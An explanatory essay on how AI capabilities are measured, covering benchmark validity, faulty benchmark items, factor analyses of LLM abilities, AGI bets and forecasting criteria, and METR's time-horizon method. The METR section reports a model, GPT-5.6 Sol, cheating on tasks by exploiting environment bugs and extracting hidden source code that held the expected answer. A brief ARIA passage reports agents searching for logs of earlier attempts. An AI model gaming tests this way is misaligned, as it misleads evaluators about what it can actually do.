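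An average score has an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives every question the same probability. The ratings therefore beat a plain average, even on benchmarks the predictor had never seen. But almost any sensible measure of difficulty would do that, so the rival predictors are a better comparison. The ratings led the trained Llama by only 0.02 on unfamiliar tasks, and by a substantial margin only on unfamiliar benchmarks. They were also much faster to use once GPT-4o had rated the questions. Processing one model's results took about four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with around 300 hours on a GPU for the Llama predictor.

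GPT-4o rated how demanding the questions were, and it was also one of the 15 models whose results were predicted. Its results were the easiest to predict, with an AUROC of 0.882, which could mean that it rated questions as demanding when it would have struggled with them itself. That explanation is less plausible because the two rival predictors, which didn't use its ratings, also predicted GPT-4o best, and because ratings from another model, DeepSeek-V3, had similar predictive power.

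The results support the ratings of the questions more directly than the ability profiles, because the predictor didn't use a model's 18 ability scores. It learned from the model's past answers which combinations of demands the model tends to fail. This difference also matters for the Sally–Anne problem, because the profiles need level 4 to mean the same thing on every scale and the predictor doesn't. The predictor is a random forest, which depends on the order of the levels on each scale and not on the distance between them, while the profiles' method for selecting questions compares levels across scales.

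Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study, says the method predicts performance by comparing a model's profile with a task's demands. It reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which the *Nature* paper reports for familiar tasks. An AUROC isn't a percentage of correct predictions. For example, OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would be 84.3% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

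Later papers use the scales for other purposes. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose small samples of benchmark questions, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to study propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. The prediction test needs to be repeated independently on newer models, since the 15 models in the study date from early 2025 or before. It also covered only written questions with a definite answer, not long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

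Kalaitzidis proposes mechanism-based tests, which are supposed to predict behaviour in new conditions better than ordinary tests do. Predictions from the demand ratings reached an AUROC of 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks without any assumption about how a model works, so that figure is a reasonable baseline for mechanism-based tests to exceed.

### What benchmarks with the same label measure

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether the 20 benchmarks measure what their designers claim. For each ability a benchmark claims to measure, they required an average level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. The average for every other ability had to be below 2. No benchmark did well on both requirements. For example, MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but the only demand that met the first requirement was attention, which a model needs to find the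 relevant details in a patient's notes. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and a benchmark made up entirely of very hard deduction problems would fail because its range of levels is too narrow.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities in these models, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. But benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as benchmarks with the same label. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format or scoring method agreed more than benchmarks with the same label. One measure from BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other tests of bias.

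This means that a higher rank on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence that a model is better at reasoning in particular. Reasoning and knowledge could still be different things, because the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a much larger model will probably be better at both.

Benchmark designers often provide little evidence that could settle the question. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that had two reviewers.

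The review also explains how a benchmark can give accurate results for its own questions but be misleading about others. The AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME problems may therefore not predict well how it would do on similar problems with larger numbers.

### Faulty questions

A benchmark can also give wrong results because its questions or answers contain mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model must change the software so that it passes certain tests. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit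 also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for models. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If the tests for those problems rejected all of a perfect programmer's solutions, the programmer would score at most about 84%. A model that had memorized the published solutions could score higher.

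Epoch AI found even more errors in FrontierMath, its own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the corrected version, released in June 2026, addresses errors in 42% of the problems. Experts had written these problems, but mistakes are probably harder to spot when few people can solve them.

Errors in the answer key distort ability estimates as well as averages. A question with a wrong answer key looks extremely difficult because even the best models seem to fail it. Item response theory can help find such questions. If strong models do no better than weak ones on a question, its slope is close to zero, and a person should check it. Some of these questions will turn out to be sound but too hard for every model so far.

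Faulty questions are difficult to filter out in advance. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for questions with wrong answers, and a researcher then checked 50 of those it rated most doubtful. The researcher agreed with GPT-4o's judgment on 32% of them, disagreed on 6%, and was uncertain about the other 62%.

### Whether human factors appear in models

The ten abilities in the definition by Hendrycks and his co-authors come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on correlations between people's test scores. If models' abilities have the same structure, the tests whose scores correlate most strongly with each other in people should also do so in models. Most of the evidence so far suggests a simpler structure, with one factor accounting for much of the difference between models' scores.

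*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 LLMs on ten common benchmarks and found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single factor accounted for 90%, compared with the 40–60% that researchers usually find in people. But the 90% comes from only 19 models and five benchmarks, all of which test mathematics, programming or academic knowledge. Adding MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, might have lowered the figure, because its scores were almost unrelated to scores on the programming benchmark (a correlation of 0.04).

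How much of the variation the first factor explains depends heavily on the choice of tests. *CogBattery* (2026) used tasks from psychological research instead of the usual AI benchmarks, and its first factor explained only 39% of the variation. Models' scores on that factor had a correlation of about 0.80 with the logarithm of their number of parameters, so size could account for about 64% (0.80²) of the differences on it.

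*CogBattery* also compared the models with people who had done some of the same tasks. Working-memory tasks correlated at 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models, while another pair of tasks correlated at 0.06 in people and 0.44 in models. Among 345 people, the tasks formed the expected groups more clearly than in models, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that the tasks are related differently in people and models, and it is no evidence that they are related in the same way.

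Factors found in models can also go out of date quickly. Zhou and colleagues point out that two factor analyses of LLMs, by Burnell and others and by Ilić and Gignac, found different factors despite using the same method only a few months apart. This is why Zhou and colleagues didn't derive their scales from correlations. They treat two abilities as distinct if many tasks could require a lot of one and little of the other, even if the two rise together in current models.

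The models' profiles show that some abilities can improve separately. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, but reasoning models did better at logic, quantitative reasoning and modelling other minds, even with only seven billion parameters. If researchers had based their list of abilities on the models of 2023, when few if any reasoning models existed, they might have merged reasoning with knowledge and missed the separate improvement in reasoning.

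It is less certain how much the separate scales improve prediction. Zhou and colleagues report that none of the smaller sets of scales they tried predicted nearly as well as the full set. A further test would give each question a single rating for overall difficulty and use it to predict recent models' results on new benchmarks. If the AUROC were within 0.01 of the figure for all 18 scales, separate dimensions would not noticeably improve prediction for those models.

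## Bets, forecasting questions and other criteria fixed in advance

A bet makes people commit to a prediction before they see the result. Its resolution criterion is the written rule for deciding who wins, and its deadline is the date when that rule must be applied. No result can refute "AI will write a prizewinning novel", because it might still happen next year. Adding "by the end of 2027" makes the claim refutable, and listing the prizes that count stops either side from redefining a win afterwards.

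A forecast with a deadline can still be hard to grade if the measure isn't fixed in advance. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of old forecasts, called this mostly false but hard to evaluate, because AI's abilities are so uneven. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a number as well as a date, saying in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The review judged this false "in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines isn't a relevant metric. That may be sensible, but the reviewer chose the metric after the deadline, and a more sympathetic reviewer could have counted lines.

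Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu left less room for this in a bet that AI would progress slowly. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if no more than one of a list of milestones occurred by the end of 2025. One milestone, which anyone with a stopwatch could judge, was a robot that washes dishes and puts them away without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average human time.

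### The Marcus–Brundage bet

*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk to a bet over his forecasts. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote it, later made a smaller bet with Miles Brundage, dated 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

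At those stakes, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. By January 2025, the 54 people who had answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting site Metaculus put his chance at 17%. The odds show little about Marcus's view, since accepting them would have made sense even if he thought Brundage was 90% likely to win. Both men promised to donate their stake whatever happens, so the loser only loses the choice of charity.

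Marcus and Brundage say that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. A system that does the six easier tasks must still do two of the hardest four for Brundage to win. As Forrester pointed out, Brundage could therefore lose even if AGI had arrived, at least by any standard that most people would meet. Marcus and Brundage agree only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, and they don't treat seven as evidence against it.

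The bet excludes physical tasks and allows some tailoring of the system to each task, but not ten completely separate systems. A task can count even if nobody has attempted it, provided that it is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The bet is therefore about what systems can do rather than what they have done, so the judges may have to decide what a system would have done.

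### Where the ten tasks stand

Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. His claim covers all ten rows of the table, but he cited no tests to support it. The last column gives other people's opinions.

| Task | What needs a judge | Related results | Other assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film and know when to laugh | The humour and the summary | – | – |
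| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the text | What an ordinary reader would see | – | "Perhaps" achieved by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions* |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality | Whether they are engaging | – | AI writes badly, according to thezvi |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours | Which games are a fair sample | Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores | – |
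| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Whether they persuade | – | – |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Whether the tests missed any bugs | – | – |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Almost everything | – | As for task 3 |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Almost everything | – | As for task 3 |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Importance, novelty and human help | Solutions to open mathematical problems | Most Anthropic staff expect one by 2027 |
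| 10. Convert published proofs into a form a computer can check | Whether the formal statement matches the original | Long machine-checked proofs | – |

A dash isn't evidence of failure, because someone may have done the task without Marcus or the review mentioning it, and a feasible task counts even if nobody has done it.

Task 4 resembles ARC-AGI-3, but it covers "almost any new video game", which would include fast games with elaborate worlds. Marcus calls Astra's result impressive but doubts that the ability is robust. A tester could check this with newly released games.

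Task 10 seems closest to success. thezvi reported in *AI #189* that OpenAI published solutions in October to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A system that can produce formal proofs of this length has much of what the task requires.

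The task in the bet is to formalise other people's proofs. An amendment requires the system to succeed on all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas. A system that formalises 95% of such papers would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and it would need a success rate of nearly 97% to have an even chance of passing. The amendment also limits how much background reading a paper may require, but gives the number of pages as "TBA".

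Task 9 depends much more on the judges. They would have to decide whether even the Riemann hypothesis counts, since there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. They would also have to decide how much Alpöge contributed, since the task allows little or no human involvement. thezvi reports in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's own staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, but their forecast doesn't show that it has made one.

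A panel that meets in early 2028 could be shown a correct theory of physics and be unable to confirm it. In November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, which supplied the computing power, praised the perseverance behind it. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and the critic Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) argues that a new theory has to be tested against data nobody has collected yet, and that this takes years and more than one group.

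### Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. The question has four conditions, which a single system must meet:

- **Conversation:** reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges can't tell from a person in text.
- **Common sense:** do well on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to in a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".
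- **Mathematics:** score at the 75th percentile of students on the SAT, the American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- **Play:** explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

According to a copy of the question from Our World in Data (2023), the system must be unified enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game.

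The median forecast on Metaculus has kept moving later. When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the median was 18 October 2025. It was April 2027 in a copy of the Metaculus page from August 2025, and August 2028 by late July 2026. The forecast date moved 16 months later during those last eleven months, even though AI systems improved a great deal.

The question's wording is why better systems haven't settled it. The SAT condition was a reasonable guard against contamination, but a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, however good it is at mathematics, and outsiders can't check. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers the conversation test the hardest because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who wants to expose a chatbot can ask for something its developer forbids, and a polite refusal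 may give it away. One trader on Manifold bet against weak AGI because of the game condition and the requirement for a unified system.

No one has an obvious reason to run the test, either. A company whose model proves theorems gains little by announcing that the model has also explored 24 rooms of a 1980s video game.

The wording was the same in 2025 and 2026, so it can't fully explain why the forecast changed. But the wording and the passing of time together could explain part of the change. Suppose forecasters think a qualifying demonstration is equally likely in any month, because it depends on whether somebody bothers to do one. In August 2025 the median forecast was 20 months away. After eleven months without a demonstration, it would still be 20 months away, in March 2028. That accounts for 11 of the 16 months by which the forecast moved back.

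If forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI in general, their forecasts for harder questions should have moved too. The forecast for Metaculus's question about a stronger "general AI system" was about 2032 when the forecast for the weaker question was 2027, and it was still October 2032 in July 2026. This slightly favours an explanation specific to the weaker question, but the earlier figure is rough and different people may have answered. Asking the same forecasters about a version of the weaker question without the limit on SAT exams would be a better check.

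Although the question is precise, it can exclude a capable system because of its training data and come close to admitting a specialised one. A forum comment, *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous…*, points out that someone could fine-tune one existing model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the game. The result would count as unified because the same network does everything, but it might be no more general than before. The Turing test would be harder to train for, since the judge can change the subject. The question's median forecast is for when a system will meet the four conditions, and people who quote it as a date for AGI are misreading it.

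### A test set in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for AGI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, Hassabis says, it would be AGI.

The Einstein test sets one enormous task instead of the four modest ones in Metaculus's question. It deals with contamination by changing what the system learns rather than counting the exam papers in its training data, and success would be hard to explain as approximate retrieval. But Hassabis also defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, and one discovery in physics wouldn't show that. Failure would show even less, because almost nobody alive in 1911 found general relativity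 either. Musk similarly objected that the test describes superintelligence, according to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

The choice of cut-off year matters too. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that current AI can't invent new explanations when data is scarce, using general relativity as the case study. Newton's physics agreed with almost every measurement, so a system that learns by correcting its errors had little to correct. It might have explained Mercury's orbit with another planet, as astronomers did. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions. One of these, that a freely falling person feels no gravity, rests on a principle Einstein published in 1907, so training data up to 1911 would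 include that principle. A 1906 cut-off would test whether a model could come up with it independently, which Zahavy thinks current AI can't do.

Michael Hla ran a small version of the experiment by training a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of old text, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* Berecki's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* reports that the model found neither relativity nor quantum physics. This is weak evidence of what a large model could do, since Hla's was tiny by current standards. There may not be enough text from before 1911 to train a large one.

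Where old text is scarce, testers can instead use simulated worlds with invented physics. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes benchmarks in which AI agents try to discover the hidden rules of such worlds, with the tools, scoring and time limits held fixed. On one benchmark, each model gets three runs per world and only the best counts, so a model that succeeds in 30% of runs would succeed in about 66% of worlds. ARIA also found that agents sometimes looked for logs of earlier attempts instead of rediscovering the rules.

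### METR's time horizon and a model that cheated

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is different from how long the model can keep running. A model may finish in minutes a task that takes a person eight hours.

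To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a task takes people, the curve can take this form:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 4 hours and *β* = 1, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. This is the curve from item response theory, but each task's difficulty is based on how long people take, so testers know it before any model attempts the task. But if a model succeeds at nearly all the long tasks, *h* is longer than any task tested, and small changes in the results can change its estimate a lot.

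In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
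|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if testers discard the attempts that involved cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Discarding those attempts gives a fair estimate only if the model would have done as well on the five tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats when it is stuck. Counting the attempts as failures measures how often the model did the work properly, but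 a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved will look less capable than it is. To measure capability, testers would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

METR had a rule before it tested Sol, so nobody could pick the most convenient of the three numbers without being noticed. But the measurement was still imprecise. If someone had claimed in advance that Sol's horizon was at least 24 hours, the standard estimate of 11.3 hours would count against the claim, but the interval includes 24. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust.

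### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI also set itself the goals of building a "research intern" system by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still fail at complex physics tasks*. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It described the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

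OpenAI set a public deadline for its "research intern" goal and says it met it. But "research intern" isn't a resolution criterion until someone specifies which tasks count, how many the system must complete and how much help it may have. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. That doesn't contradict OpenAI's description, since interns need help too, but the same figures could have counted as a failure under a stricter definition. OpenAI also made the measurements and announced the result itself, so sceptics have no independent judgement to consult.

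### Who should write, run and judge the tests

Two people who disagree are the best people to write a criterion, since each will object to wording that favours the other. Marcus and Brundage wrote their criteria this way and also let outsiders improve them. Their mathematics task originally covered arbitrary proofs, but they narrowed it after Daniel Litt raised concerns. A company or critic who writes a criterion alone has no opponent with a reason to look for such problems.

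Whoever runs the test needs access to the model and freedom to publish. METR had unusually good access to Sol, including its raw reasoning, but its report needed OpenAI's approval under their agreement. METR says the review did not change its conclusions and that it was free to publish anything based only on public information. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A better contract would let the company remove trade secrets from the report but not the score.

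Judges shouldn't have a financial stake in the result. After Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, a crypto executive called him the "most credible referee", according to Fortune. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, and he did, because Nvidia had invested in OpenAI. For screenplays and obituaries, judges could read the AI's work mixed in with people's, without knowing which is which.

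A bet on a benchmark score needs a way to handle errors in the benchmark. CritPt, a set of unpublished physics problems, looked ideal for such a bet in 2025, when the best model scored 9.1%. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, Yale researchers and their colleagues have since examined 250 answers that graders had marked wrong on several physics benchmarks, and found that only 12 were real physics errors. One model scored about 32% on CritPt and 94.4% on the 54 problems the researchers kept. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the second covers fewer problems and allows four attempts at each. Still, anyone who had bet on the original scores could have lost because of errors in the benchmark. A bet could allow for this by letting an independent expert remove faulty questions without seeing which side benefits.

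The Marcus–Brundage terms leave the choice of judges to mutual agreement. The two men would be wise to choose them well before the deadline, while neither knows which judge would favor him. OpenAI also has time to improve how its March 2028 goal will be judged. It could agree with an outside group on a sample of research projects, the amount of human help allowed and the number of failures that would count as missing the goal, and let that group announce the result.
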